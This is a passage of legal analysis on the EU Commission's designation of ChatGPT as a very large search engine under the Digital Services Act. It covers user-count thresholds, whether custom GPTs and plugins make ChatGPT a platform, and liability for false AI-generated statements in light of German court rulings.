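Part of the disagreement may come from the wording of Article 3(q). In discussing the threshold, Lorente and Gardhouse quote it as referring to information "indexed or presented", but the official text has "indexed *and* presented". Under their wording, an answer from the model's memory would qualify just by appearing on the screen, while the official wording requires it to come from an index as well.

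The Commission's guidance on marketplaces does not justify counting all ChatGPT users. Under that guidance, a marketplace that sells its own goods alongside other people's must count every visitor, because anyone who opens it will see third-party listings. ChatGPT also combines its own content with other people's on one interface, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service", but a user who gets an answer without a search sees no web pages.

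None of this affected the designation, because the search users alone were enough to meet the threshold. But it would matter for a smaller chatbot with, say, 60 million EU users, of whom 30 million see search results in a typical month. That chatbot would be a very large search engine under Lorente and Gardhouse's approach, but not under the wording of Article 3(q).

### Why the decision took ten months

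User numbers cannot explain the ten-month gap between OpenAI's first figure above the threshold and the designation. In February 2026, Verfassungsblog called the quantitative case "unambiguous" and turned directly to whether ChatGPT met the definition of a search engine. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that OpenAI's next figure, published on 27 April, was even higher, but that the Commission was still assessing how to classify the service.

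The Commission had treated ChatGPT's category as the open question from the start. On the day OpenAI reported 120.4 million users, a spokesperson said that ChatGPT could "potentially" be in scope and that this needed a case-by-case analysis, as Euronews (2025) reported. The Commission's November 2025 review also put classification before the threshold, stating that AI systems would face the strictest rules if the Commission found that they met the definition of a platform or a search engine, and once they reached the threshold. The review added that services increasingly combine functions from both categories, or mix them with functions outside both.

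The Commission can designate a service much faster when the category is familiar. It made its first 19 designations in April 2023, about two months after the first user numbers were due. The online shop Shein reported 108 million users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it two months later. Like ChatGPT, Shein was a hybrid: it was a retailer that had opened its site to other sellers. But a marketplace is a standard example of an online platform, whereas no chatbot had been through the process before ChatGPT.

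The delay was therefore most likely due to the difficulty of the classification, but the comparison cannot rule out political caution or a wish to announce three designations together.

### What the courts have said about user numbers

The leading case is *Zalando v Commission*, which the General Court decided on 3 September 2025. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own stock and lets other sellers sell on its site through a partner programme. The court held that only the partner programme made Zalando an online platform. The Commission had counted all of the site's 83 million users, but Zalando put the relevant number at about 30 million, based on the partners' share of sales.

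The General Court sided with the Commission because Zalando could not tell which of its visitors had seen information from partners, so the Commission could treat all 83 million as having seen it (Court of Justice of the EU, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation*, 2025). The two groups were hard to separate because, when Zalando and a partner sold the same item, customers saw a single product page and learned who the seller was only after choosing a size, for example. The law firm Slaughter and May expects the ruling to affect other hybrid services most, such as streaming sites that mix users' uploads with their own programmes (*Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation*).

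The Zalando judgment gives the Commission little reason to replace the figure for ChatGPT's search users with a count of everyone who uses ChatGPT. The court allowed the larger number because Zalando could not separate its users, whereas OpenAI already does. The judgment would become relevant if OpenAI stopped separating users who see search results from those who don't, perhaps because search had become part of nearly every answer. The Commission could then presume that all users had seen search results.

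According to Garot's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, the court also accepted that a broad definition might lead some services to report too many users, but considered this harmless when the only question is whether a service is above a threshold. Undercounting, however, would defeat the purpose of the law. A provider may leave out people who visited by accident and saw no hosted content, but not people who never registered, bought nothing or refused cookies. Those rulings concern platforms, though the point about thresholds applies equally to search engines.

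A week after *Zalando*, the General Court was stricter with the Commission in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) and a parallel case brought by Meta. Both cases concerned the annual fee that very large services pay for their own supervision. The fee depends partly on user numbers, and the Commission had set out a common method for counting users in its individual fee decisions. The court annulled those decisions because the method belonged in a delegated act. It left the fees in place for the time being and gave the Commission a year, until 10 September 2026, to adopt the act. That date is ten days after the Commission designated ChatGPT. The Commission has appealed.

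OpenAI could try to argue from these rulings that the Commission should not have designated any service without a binding method. This is unlikely to succeed, because in *Zalando* the court upheld the designation although no such method existed, and rejected the complaint that the rules were too vague. Zalando's and Amazon's appeals to the Court of Justice were both pending when Garot wrote. According to EU Law Analysis (2026), Amazon had argued that the whole system of special rules for very large platforms violated fundamental rights, and the General Court had rejected all its arguments.

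In June 2026, the General Court annulled part of a Commission designation decision under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The court upheld the finding that Meta's Messenger was a gatekeeper service, including how the Commission had counted users, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. But it annulled the decision for Facebook Marketplace because the Commission had relied only on data from the previous three years and ignored changes that Meta made shortly before the designation, according to Agence Europe's *General Court annulls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace*. A company whose service had just shrunk or changed could make the same argument by analogy under the DSA, but ChatGPT search was growing, and OpenAI's next figure was 26.5 million higher.

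A company that published its own figure can ask a court to correct it, as Zalando did when it tried to replace 83 million with 30 million, but it needs data to support the lower number. OpenAI states on its page that the average exists "solely" for DSA compliance and that nobody should rely on it for other purposes. This disclaimer does not help OpenAI contest a designation, because designation is part of applying the DSA. OpenAI does have a financial reason to improve its method, because the supervisory fee rises with the number of users and an overcount could increase it even if the correct figure would still be above the threshold.

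## What counts as an online platform, and where ChatGPT falls short

ChatGPT stores a lot of information for its users but shows very little of it to the public, which may be why the Commission did not class it as an online platform. Custom GPTs, which users could build and publish, came close to meeting the definition of a platform, but OpenAI is now retiring them.

### Hosting and dissemination to the public

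To be an online platform under Article 3(i), a service must both host users' information and disseminate it to the public. A cloud drive that only stores files meets only the first requirement.

Article 3(k) defines dissemination to the public as making information available to "a potentially unlimited number of third parties" at the request of the user who provided it. The European Union explained in recital 14 how to apply this test:

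- People who use the service must be able to reach the information easily, without any further action by the person who supplied it. Whether anyone actually looks at it makes no difference.
- A service can require people to register or join a group, as long as it admits them automatically. If a human decides who gets in, the information inside is not public.
- Emails and private messages do not count, because the sender chooses a finite number of recipients. Public groups and open channels can count.
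- The user who supplied the information must have directly requested its dissemination.

OpenAI runs two message boards that seem to fall on different sides of this line. Its *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 describes a Developer Forum, where developers ask each other for help, and a separate, invitation-only OpenAI Forum. Posts on the Developer Forum are public, but those on the OpenAI Forum probably are not if a person chooses whom to invite.

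Article 3(i) also has an exception for services that publish users' information only as a side feature. The feature must be minor and, for objective technical reasons, unusable without the main service, and the company must not have combined the two to avoid the rules. Recital 13 gives the example of the comments section of an online newspaper, which is secondary to the news. Comments on a social network do not qualify if they are clearly more than a minor feature.

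Reddit passes both steps easily. Its users post in communities devoted to particular topics, and Reddit stores the posts and shows them to other people at the users' request. Roblox is a less obvious case because its users publish games instead of text or pictures. But the DSA refers to "information" without limiting its form, and the European Commission treated the games as third-party content that users disseminate to the public. Publishing is central to both services, so neither could rely on the exception. The law firm Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026) describes the two designations as following "familiar logic".

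### The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a host

ChatGPT can be a platform only if it first stores information that users provide, at their request. Legal scholars disagree about whether it does.

Lorente and Gardhouse quote the main argument against classing ChatGPT as a hosting service from a 2023 article by Hacker and colleagues. The article argues that users request information through their prompts but "can hardly be said to provide" it, because the model produces the text. Hacker and colleagues also rely on the EU Court of Justice's 2011 ruling in L'Oréal v eBay, which they read as meaning that a company can lose its status as a host by giving up its neutral position, for example by promoting its users' offers. A company whose model writes the text interferes even more than one that promotes other people's text.

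The first part of this argument is right about ChatGPT's answers, and Lorente and Gardhouse accept that the answers do not meet the definition. The eBay ruling supports the argument less, because it concerned whether eBay could rely on an exemption from liability. Article 3 defines hosting by storage and does not mention neutrality, so a service could be a host and still not qualify for the exemption.

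Lorente and Gardhouse respond that users do supply their prompts and the instructions for custom GPTs. They argue that sending a prompt is also an implicit request to store it, since ChatGPT could not hold a coherent conversation without keeping what the user has already written. Users can also reopen and continue old conversations. They add that an indirect request should be enough, because recital 14 requires a "direct request" for dissemination, while the DSA has no such wording for storage.

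This argument is too broad if it covers every prompt. Online banks and tax calculators also have to keep what a customer types, and few people would call them hosting services. Lorente and Gardhouse note that OpenAI keeps temporary chats for 30 days, but someone who chooses a temporary chat is hardly asking OpenAI to store it. Nor are users asking for storage when OpenAI keeps their prompts to train future models, which it does for its own purposes.

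Saved chat history is a better example of hosting. Users can return to their conversations, archive them or delete them, much as they would with files in a cloud drive. Custom GPTs are a clearer example still, because their builders write instructions and upload reference files so that OpenAI will store them. In Verfassungsblog, Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi suggest a third basis, the stored feedback that a chatbot uses to personalise search results. This basis is weaker, because users do not normally give feedback in order to have it stored.

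Hacker et al. and their critics are therefore partly discussing different text. A saved conversation contains the user's prompts and the model's answers. OpenAI hosts at least the prompts, which is enough to make ChatGPT a host for some of what it stores.

Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that all search engines are hosts, because they store queries to improve and personalise results and to target advertising. If so, ChatGPT search would be a host too. Lorente and Gardhouse add that the legislators rejected a proposal to make search engines a separate type of intermediary, which implies that search engines belong to one of the three existing types. But this history is not evidence for hosting in particular. According to a footnote in their article, the Council, which represents the member states, wanted search engines to have the liability limits that apply to caching.

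### What ChatGPT shows to the public

Most of ChatGPT's features fail at the second step, dissemination. The table applies both steps to the main ones.

| Feature | State in early December 2026 | Does OpenAI host what users supply? | Does it disseminate it to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Available | Disputed | No |
| Saved chat history | Available | Probably | No |
| Conversation shared by link | Available | Probably | Doubtful |
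| Public custom GPTs | Usable, but OpenAI is retiring them | Yes | Probably |
| Public plugin directory | Available on all plans | Yes | Probably |

In an ordinary conversation, ChatGPT shows its answer only to the person who asked, and saving the conversation does not change who can see it. Millions of people may get much the same answer to a common question, but no user supplied that answer or asked OpenAI to spread it. Even if OpenAI trained a new model on a user's prompt and part of it appeared in someone else's conversation, this would not be dissemination under the DSA, because the user had not directly asked OpenAI to spread it.

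**Shared links** are a closer case. A user can create a link to a conversation, and anyone with the link can open it without approval. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that this is still not dissemination to the public, because ChatGPT does not list shared conversations in a searchable directory or a feed. Recital 14 supports their view, since other users cannot easily reach the conversation until its owner also passes on the link. One could argue the opposite, because a link can reach an unlimited number of people and nobody decides who may open it.

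Even if shared links counted as dissemination, the exception for minor features would probably apply, because link sharing is a small part of ChatGPT and has no use without the conversations. The model also wrote much of the text in a shared conversation, so that text may not count as provided by the user. But someone who pastes a ChatGPT answer into a Reddit post has provided it to Reddit, and sharing an answer by link may be similar.

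ChatGPT could qualify as a platform if OpenAI made shared conversations easy to find. Lorente and Gardhouse suggest a public gallery or a search function would be enough. They think Meta's chatbot may already meet the definition, because Meta has introduced features that share users' conversations publicly.

Lorente and Gardhouse call ChatGPT partly a platform mainly because of custom GPTs. A builder gave the GPT instructions, could upload files for it to consult, and could publish it in the GPT Store, a public directory inside ChatGPT where any registered user could find and use it. This closely matches recital 14, since nobody has to approve each new user and a GPT counts as public even if hardly anyone opens it. By choosing to publish, the builder also directly requests dissemination.

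A custom GPT could count as content that its builder disseminates, even though its users mostly read text that the model writes and not the builder's instructions or files. They do see the builder's description and suggested opening questions, but these are brief. The Commission treated Roblox games as content that their creators disseminate, although players experience a game without reading the code behind it.

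The exception for minor features is a bigger problem. When Lorente and Gardhouse apply Article 3(i) to custom GPTs, they quote the definition without the exception. Custom GPTs work only inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* states that builders cannot embed them in other websites. OpenAI could therefore argue that they are a minor function of a larger service. Whether that is right depends on how many people use them and on whether the restriction is technically necessary or a business choice. The GPT Store has a front page and ranks popular GPTs, which makes it look more substantial than a newspaper's comments section.

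Custom GPTs were already in decline by the time of the designation. *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a post on OpenAI's Developer Forum, quotes the company's help pages as they stood on 18 August, when personal accounts, including paid ones, could no longer create or publish GPTs, although business and education customers still could. On 26 October, OpenAI stopped most Enterprise customers from creating new GPTs. It has set 11 December as the standard retirement date for their existing GPTs, with some extensions to February 2027. Existing public GPTs remain usable for now.

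**Plugins** are replacing them. A plugin combines instructions with connections to outside services, such as Slack. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes a public directory, available on every plan, with categories such as "Popular" and "New & Noteworthy". A plugin made in a company workspace starts private, and listing it in the company's own directory does not make it public. Outside developers must submit a plugin for review before it can appear in the public directory, and they choose when to publish it once OpenAI approves it.

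The public plugin directory resembles an app store, and the Commission has designated both Apple's App Store and Google Play as very large online platforms. OpenAI's review of each plugin does not prevent the directory from being a platform, because the test in Recital 14 is whether a human selects who can see the information, not whether someone checks it before publication. OpenAI could again rely on the exception for minor features, but this will become harder if plugins become a major part of how people use ChatGPT.

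OpenAI's other sharing features are less important or no longer active. According to its help-centre index, *ChatGPT*, OpenAI began retiring group chats on 9 July 2026, more than seven weeks before the designation, and has discontinued Sora, its video generator. Users can still create shareable profiles and use them to display websites they have made with ChatGPT Sites. They control who can see a profile, so it might count as dissemination to the public if it is open to everyone, but would not if it is limited to chosen people. ChatGPT does not appear to have a general public feed of users' posts.

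### Why custom GPTs did not make ChatGPT a very large platform

The most practical obstacle was that OpenAI does not publish a user count for custom GPTs. It does not publish one for plugins either. To get a figure for custom GPTs, the Commission would have had to investigate a feature that OpenAI was already closing to new personal creators.

ChatGPT's mostly private use also counted against the platform label, but was not enough to rule it out. People use WhatsApp mainly for private messages too, but the Commission designated it a platform because of its Channels feature. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) calls WhatsApp a "hybrid service" and says its private messaging remains outside the platform definition.

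Unlike with ChatGPT, the Commission could show that WhatsApp's public feature, Channels, was very large by itself. After WhatsApp reported that it had crossed the threshold of 45 million EU users, the Commission checked how many people used Channels as opposed to private messaging, according to Agence Europe's *WhatsApp named 26th Very Large Online Platform by DSA*. To make a comparable case against ChatGPT, the Commission would have needed to show that custom GPTs alone met that threshold.

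Lorente and Gardhouse argue that if ChatGPT as a whole is a platform, everyone who submits a prompt is an active recipient, because users count if they ask a platform to host information, whether or not anyone else sees it. That would easily put ChatGPT over the user threshold. But it would also count a large number of private users as platform users because of a little-used public feature. The Commission did not do this with WhatsApp, where far more people send private messages than follow a channel.

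### The comparison with Grok

The anonymous Commission official whom Stieffatre quoted in February 2026 gave a simpler explanation: ChatGPT can direct users to websites and is not built into a social network, unlike Grok, which is part of X.

The first half of this explanation supports calling ChatGPT a search engine but gives no reason to reject the platform label, since Reddit users also often direct each other to websites. The comparison with Grok is more useful, because Grok and ChatGPT are both chatbots that can write answers and search the web. If they would get different labels, the label must depend on the service around the chatbot rather than on the technology.

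One reading is that a chatbot inside X is part of X, which was already a designated platform, so the Commission does not need to classify it separately. The Commission's October 2025 statement about AI models inside other services, which Agence Europe also reported, supports this reading. By the same logic, a chatbot built into Bing would be covered by Bing's designation as a search engine.

X also lets users question Grok in a public thread, where other people can read both the question and the answer. The question, at least, is information that a user supplied and asked X to publish. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, the exchange stays private unless they share it.

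The official's remark fits the first explanation better, since it refers to integration and not to who can see the answers. Either way, the remark would not justify treating every version of Grok as a platform, because Grok also has its own website and app, where a private conversation is much like one with ChatGPT. If the Commission applied the official's reasoning consistently, it would have to assess the standalone version separately.

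### Whether ChatGPT could have both labels

The DSA's platform and search engine categories are not mutually exclusive. Under recital 15, when a company's services are covered by different rules, each set of rules applies only to the services within its scope. Google Search, for example, is classed as a very large search engine, while Google's YouTube and Google Play are classed as very large platforms. The definitions also allow both labels to apply to parts of a single product, though that would be less familiar.

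Lorente and Gardhouse favour this approach. They call ChatGPT a "hybrid" of a search engine and a platform, and want OpenAI to assess the risks of both. The Commission also used "hybrid" in its August decision, but it meant a service that converses and searches the web, and it classed that service only as a search engine. It also used the word for WhatsApp, which combines a platform with private messaging. The Commission's use of "hybrid" is therefore not evidence that it considers ChatGPT partly a platform.

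Some of OpenAI's services may already be platforms without being very large ones. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search feature, the catalogue of GPTs, the Developer Forum and an early version of Sora. It refers to complaint handling, out-of-court disputes and suspensions under Articles 20, 21 and 23, which apply to online platforms but not to search engines. The letter does not link these articles to particular services, so OpenAI may have had only the forum or Sora in mind, or it may have followed the rules as a precaution.

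To designate part of ChatGPT as a platform as well, the Commission would need to identify a public part that is more than a minor feature and has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The plugin directory is now the most likely candidate. If OpenAI or the Commission found that the directory had that many users, the Commission could designate it as a very large platform and keep the existing search engine designation.

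## Whether the platform label would have exempted OpenAI from liability

Calling ChatGPT an online platform would probably not have protected OpenAI from liability for what the model writes. The Next Web took the opposite view on 4 September 2026, under a headline claiming that the platform label "would have handed OpenAI a liability shield". The argument has four steps:

- Platform law gives companies "safe harbour", a protection from liability for content on their services.
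- Companies have this protection because other people supply the content.
- If ChatGPT were a platform, its answers would look like other people's content, which OpenAI merely hosts.
- The Commission avoided this concession by choosing the search engine label.

The claim is more qualified in the body of the article than in the headline. According to the body, OpenAI gains the protection only if a conversation between a person and a machine counts as user-generated content.

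The article quotes nobody at the Commission in support of the last step. The Commission's public explanation, reproduced by Pinsent Masons, describes ChatGPT's functions without mentioning liability. The anonymous official who compared ChatGPT with Grok in February did not mention it either, at least in the remarks Stieffatre published. Vermeulen and Lemoine, writing in Tech Policy Press, attribute the label to the definition of a search engine and the DSA's technological neutrality. The unpublished decision may discuss liability, but for now it is a guess that liability motivated the Commission's choice.

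### What Articles 4 to 6 protect

"Safe harbour" is the informal name for what the DSA calls exemptions from liability. The European Union wrote one for each type of intermediary service:

| Exemption | What the provider is not liable for | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit (Article 4) | Information it transmits for a user, or that people reach through its network | It does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information |
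| Caching (Article 5) | Temporary copies that make delivery faster or more secure | It does not change the information, respects the source's rules on access and updating, and removes the copy once it knows that the original is gone or that a court or authority has ordered removal |
| Hosting (Article 6) | Information it stores at a user's request | It does not know of the illegal content, or removes it quickly after finding out |

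Online platforms have no exemption of their own. They rely on Article 6, like any other host.

A host can learn of illegal content from its own checks or from a complaint, if the complaint is precise enough for a diligent company to identify and assess the content. Knowing in general that some people misuse the service does not count as knowledge of illegal content. When someone claims damages, the host also loses the exemption if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. Article 8 prevents authorities from requiring a provider to monitor everything it stores.

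All three exemptions still let courts order a provider to end or prevent an infringement, so the victim of a defamatory post can seek an injunction against a host that has done nothing wrong. The exemption mainly protects a host from damages for the time before it knew about the post.

Under Recital 17, the exemptions establish only when a provider cannot be liable, and other EU or national law determines when it is. A company without an exemption may therefore still win a defamation case, for example because the statement was true or the claimant could not prove fault where the law requires it.

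A provider must also be neutral. The EU's Court of Justice developed this test in *Google France* (2010), a case about advertisers who had bought other companies' brand names as keywords on Google. The court held that Google could use the hosting exemption for the advertisements only if its role was technical, automatic and passive, so that it neither knew about nor controlled what it stored. Charging for the advertisements did not make Google active, but helping to write them could. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the court applied the same test to a marketplace and held that eBay could not use the exemption for offers it had promoted or whose presentation it had helped to optimise.

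The legislators put this test into recital 18 of the DSA. A provider loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it "knowledge of, or control over" the information. More importantly for chatbots, the recital therefore rules out the exemptions for information that comes from the provider itself.

The test for the exemption covers control as well as knowledge. OpenAI could fairly argue that it lacks knowledge, because ChatGPT is automatic too and nobody at the company knows what a particular answer contains, but OpenAI trains the model and decides how it behaves. Recital 18 protects the automatic processing of information that *users* provide. If Google could lose the exemption for helping to word an advertisement, a company whose model words the entire answer seems unlikely to keep it.

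### Why the exemption does not depend on the label

Articles 4 to 6 apply to activities, such as storing a user's files, and do not mention designation. A cloud drive that shows nothing to the public can use the hosting exemption without being a platform, and a small forum has the same exemption as Reddit. Designation adds duties but no protection from liability, so Reddit was no better protected on 31 August, when the Commission designated it, than the day before.

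If OpenAI hosts the files that people upload to custom GPTs, Article 6 can protect it from liability for those files whether the Commission classes ChatGPT as a platform, a search engine or neither.

A platform label would not have extended the liability exemption to the model's answers either. Zalando, for example, is a platform only for its partner programme and would have no exemption for a false claim in a product description it had written itself. Similarly, the Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform because of the material users publish in custom GPTs, without deciding anything about ordinary conversations.

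The Next Web's argument would be stronger if the Commission had labelled ChatGPT a platform because of those conversations. The Commission would then have had to find that the answers were information provided by users, perhaps because users' prompts had triggered them. Article 82 of the DSA bars national courts from contradicting a Commission decision on the same matter, so OpenAI could have cited that finding in its defence against defamation claims.

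But even Lorente and Gardhouse, the main supporters of the platform label, do not treat the model's answers as hosted information. The Commission would have needed a far more radical theory than theirs to give OpenAI the liability exemption that The Next Web feared.

### Whether search engines have an exemption

The search engine label raises a similar problem, because Article 3(j) defines a search engine as an intermediary service. If calling ChatGPT a platform implies that it handles other people's information, so does calling it a search engine, and OpenAI could cite the Commission's decision to argue that it does.

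The Next Web had itself reported that search engines have some protection from liability. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* that a Munich court had removed the "search-engine liability shield" from AI summaries. If search engines have this protection, the Commission could not be sure that calling ChatGPT a search engine would deny it to OpenAI.

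The DSA leaves unsettled how far search engines are protected from liability, because recital 28 covers them only if they qualify as a conduit, a cache or a host. Recital 29 gives examples of each type but does not list general web search. The nearest example is "paid referencing services", meaning search advertising, which the recital classes as hosting. This matches *Google France*, where the advertisers had supplied the text and asked Google to store it.

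Ordinary search results are harder to classify because a crawler collects the pages, usually without any request from their owners. Article 3(b) defines a recipient of a service as someone who uses it, for example to seek information or to make information accessible. A website owner who allows Google's crawler in to attract visitors arguably fits that definition. But recital 77 leaves the owners of indexed websites out of a search engine's user count, which suggests that the legislators did not see them as ordinary users.

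The Council's rejected proposal to give search engines the caching exemption would have settled which exemption applied to them. That exemption is in one respect more generous than the one for hosting. A host must act once it knows that content is illegal, whereas a caching service must remove its copy only once it learns that the original has been taken down or that a court or authority has ordered removal. Under the Council's proposal, a search engine could have kept a link to a defamatory page after the victim complained, as long as the page stayed online and nobody had ordered its removal. The search engine label would then have given more protection than the platform label, at least for ordinary results.

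Botero Arcila wrote in 2023, as quoted by Lorente and Gardhouse, that search engines "don't fit squarely in the definition of any of the intermediaries", but she thought they could count as hosts under the broad approach that the Court of Justice had taken to Google. She compared ChatGPT, which stores queries and user information on its servers, with Google's advertising service. Lorente and Gardhouse also conclude that search engines are hosts. If they are right, OpenAI could claim the same exemption, Article 6, under either label.

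This theory would still do little for OpenAI in a defamation case. Article 6 protects a host only from liability for information it stores at its users' request, and a search engine stores at most their queries. A person defamed by ChatGPT is complaining about the answer, not the query. Botero Arcila's comparison with advertising has the same weakness, because the brand owners objected to text that advertisers had supplied and Google had stored.

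The other two exemptions fit ChatGPT's answers no better, because both require the provider to leave the information unchanged. Recital 21 allows technical manipulations that do not affect the integrity of the information. Compressing an image would be allowed, but a paraphrase that combines five web pages is much more than a technical change. OpenAI has a better claim to an exemption for the links and page titles that ChatGPT displays, which are close to ordinary search results.

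### Whether a text generator can be an intermediary

In Il Sole 24 Ore, Marco Bassini goes beyond the exemptions and questions whether ChatGPT belongs under the DSA at all. He argues that the law assumes an intermediary is essentially neutral towards the content and has no editorial responsibility for it. Search engines fit this description because they generally show content that other people produced, but most generative AI output does not appear to be produced by other people.

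Bassini acknowledges that the words "in any format" in Article 3(j) could be used in reply, but notes that generative AI did not yet play a significant role when the legislators wrote the definition in 2022.

The reply holds for the form of an answer but not for the source of its content, since a search cannot have found an accusation that appears on no page. Joan Barata made a related point before the designation, telling Tech Policy Press that regulators would need to distinguish tools that purely assist with searching from "the delivery of elaborated answers, even if originally based on search".

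Bassini's point about neutrality is a more convincing objection to the exemption than to the designation. Neither the definition of a search engine nor that of hosting requires neutrality, and recital 18 still calls a company that plays an active role a "provider of intermediary services".

On this reading, OpenAI can have all the duties of a very large search engine without being exempt from liability for the text its model writes. The Commission could have reached the same result by classing ChatGPT as a platform, though The Next Web treats it as an advantage of the search engine label.

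This does not fully answer Bassini, because ChatGPT must still be a conduit, a cache or a host in some respect. Its retrieval of web pages and storage of prompts are the functions most likely to qualify. If neither does, OpenAI has neither the Act's duties nor its exemptions from liability.

### A false accusation, found or invented

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether a roofer is reliable, and ChatGPT falsely answers that he has a conviction for fraud. The accusation might come from a local blog post that ChatGPT summarised accurately and linked to, or the model might have invented it.

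In both versions, a court would start with national defamation law. The DSA matters only if OpenAI can use an exemption to defeat the roofer's claim.

Neither label should exempt OpenAI from liability for the invented accusation. No website supplied it, and the user only asked a question. Under recital 18, OpenAI has no exemption for information it provides itself. To avoid this conclusion, it would have to persuade the court that the user provided the accusation, even though the user had never heard it before.

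The accurate summary is a harder case, and here the search engine label helps OpenAI more than the platform label would. Platforms rely on the hosting exemption in Article 6, which covers information that a user asked the service to store. The blogger never gave the post to ChatGPT, so the exemption would not cover the post even if ChatGPT were classed as a platform. With ChatGPT classed as a search engine, OpenAI could at least argue that the blogger wrote the accusation, that ChatGPT only helped the user find it, and that recital 28 leaves room for an exemption. This argument is reasonably strong for the link but weak for the summary, because ChatGPT chose the summary's words and may have left out context that made the blogger sound less certain.

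The platform label would fit better if the accusation were in a file someone had uploaded to a public custom GPT. OpenAI might then be exempt from liability for the file until the roofer complained. But the exemption would come from storing the file, so it would be the same under the search engine label. It would not automatically cover a new answer that the model wrote from the file.

Even if OpenAI had a hosting exemption, it would have to act quickly on a complaint to keep it. This is harder for a chatbot than for a forum such as Reddit, which can delete the post. ChatGPT may generate the same accusation again in different words, so OpenAI would need to prevent that as well as remove any stored copy.

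### What courts have decided so far

The closest real case to the invented accusation involves Google. In January 2026, people who typed the name of a Munich publishing house into Google got an autocomplete suggestion containing the German word for "scam". If they accepted it, Google showed them an AI Overview, a summary placed above the search results, with the claim that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. The summary included details of the supposed scheme, including subscription traps, and advice on what to do. The system had confused the publisher and its subsidiary with unrelated companies.

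The publishers complained on 2 February, by letter and email and then through Google's online form. A similar overview appeared eight days later. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, issued a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

The court treated the overview as Google's own content because Google's AI had summarised and evaluated the search results in its own words and under its own headings. More importantly, the AI had made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The first source listed, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers. The court also held Google responsible for the AI's output because Google had introduced the system and alone had influence over its algorithms.

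Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every source.

Google also relied on German courts' lenient treatment of ordinary search results. Under a 2018 ruling of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a search engine has to act only after a specific complaint about an obvious violation, because it cannot be expected to investigate every page on the web. The Munich court found that this reasoning did not apply to AI summaries, because Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anybody, and people can use the internet without such summaries. If the old rule applied, victims of an invented claim might also have nobody to sue, since the linked websites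 had never made the claim.

LG München I therefore refused Google both the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the DSA and the German protection for search engines. The ruling is a useful test of The Next Web's argument, because Google Search had been a designated very large search engine for three years and the court held Google responsible without needing to classify it differently. The article of 4 September ended by predicting that "some regulator, somewhere" would have to decide whether a company is responsible for a sentence its model wrote. A court had already decided this three months earlier, in a ruling The Next Web had reported.

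Still, the ruling is limited because it is a first-instance decision in preliminary proceedings, and most of its reasoning concerns German law. It awarded no damages. The court dismissed the Article 6 argument in a single clause because Google was not acting only as a host. It also left open whether a company must check an AI answer before anyone complains, since the publishers had already complained. Google announced an appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026).

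A Berlin court reached a different result four days after the Munich ruling, in a case closer to the accurate summary. A perfume maker objected to AI Overviews that recommended cheaper "scent twins" of its products and linked to the sellers. The court rejected the claim that Google was using the maker's trademarks. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the summaries largely stayed within the ordinary search results and that each statement had a supporting link. A reasonable user would therefore see the summaries as presenting other people's information.

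Lawyers disagree about how consistent the two decisions are. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) says the courts took markedly different views of a search engine's role, and considers the Berlin approach closer to the traditional distinction between intermediaries and publishers. SKW Schwarz thinks the decisions do not necessarily contradict each other, because both courts asked whether the text still looked like a search result or had become the provider's own statement.

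SKW Schwarz's reading is more persuasive, since one overview contained invented facts and the other followed its sources. But the Berlin case was about trademark use, so it does not establish that the DSA exempts accurate summaries from liability. The Munich court also objected to how Google's AI had reorganised and evaluated its material, and SKW Schwarz warns that such reworking could make a company liable even without invented facts.

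Grünecker finds further support for the Berlin approach in the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat AI model providers as authors of everything their models generate. The code adds little support, because it is not binding legislation and transparency rules can leave open whether the companies are authors.

Two German decisions from 2025 are consistent with the Munich ruling. In September, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for an incorrect AI Overview, but dismissed a surgeon's claim because the summary was not false, PPC Land reports. The same month, a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, the company behind Grok, after Grok's account on X made a false claim about the funding of the campaign group Campact. The court attributed the post to xAI, and X's designation as a platform did not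 make it third-party content. The comparison with OpenAI is imperfect because the order was against the company running the account and did not concern X's liability as a host.

A company without an exemption from liability can still win a lawsuit, as one American case shows, though American cases cannot settle how the DSA works. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what the journalist who asked the question already knew. It also found that Walters had not proved fault or harm. OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law, without an exemption for intermediaries. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026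 Google failed to get a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false AI statements dismissed. That decision lets the case continue but does not establish that Google is liable.

### What remains of the argument

The Next Web is right that treating a model's answers as its users' content would be a major concession to OpenAI. A regulator that wants to call a chatbot a platform should therefore specify which information users supply. But the choice between the platform and search engine labels does not settle whether the answers count as users' content. OpenAI's liability for an accusation that ChatGPT invents should be the same under either label.

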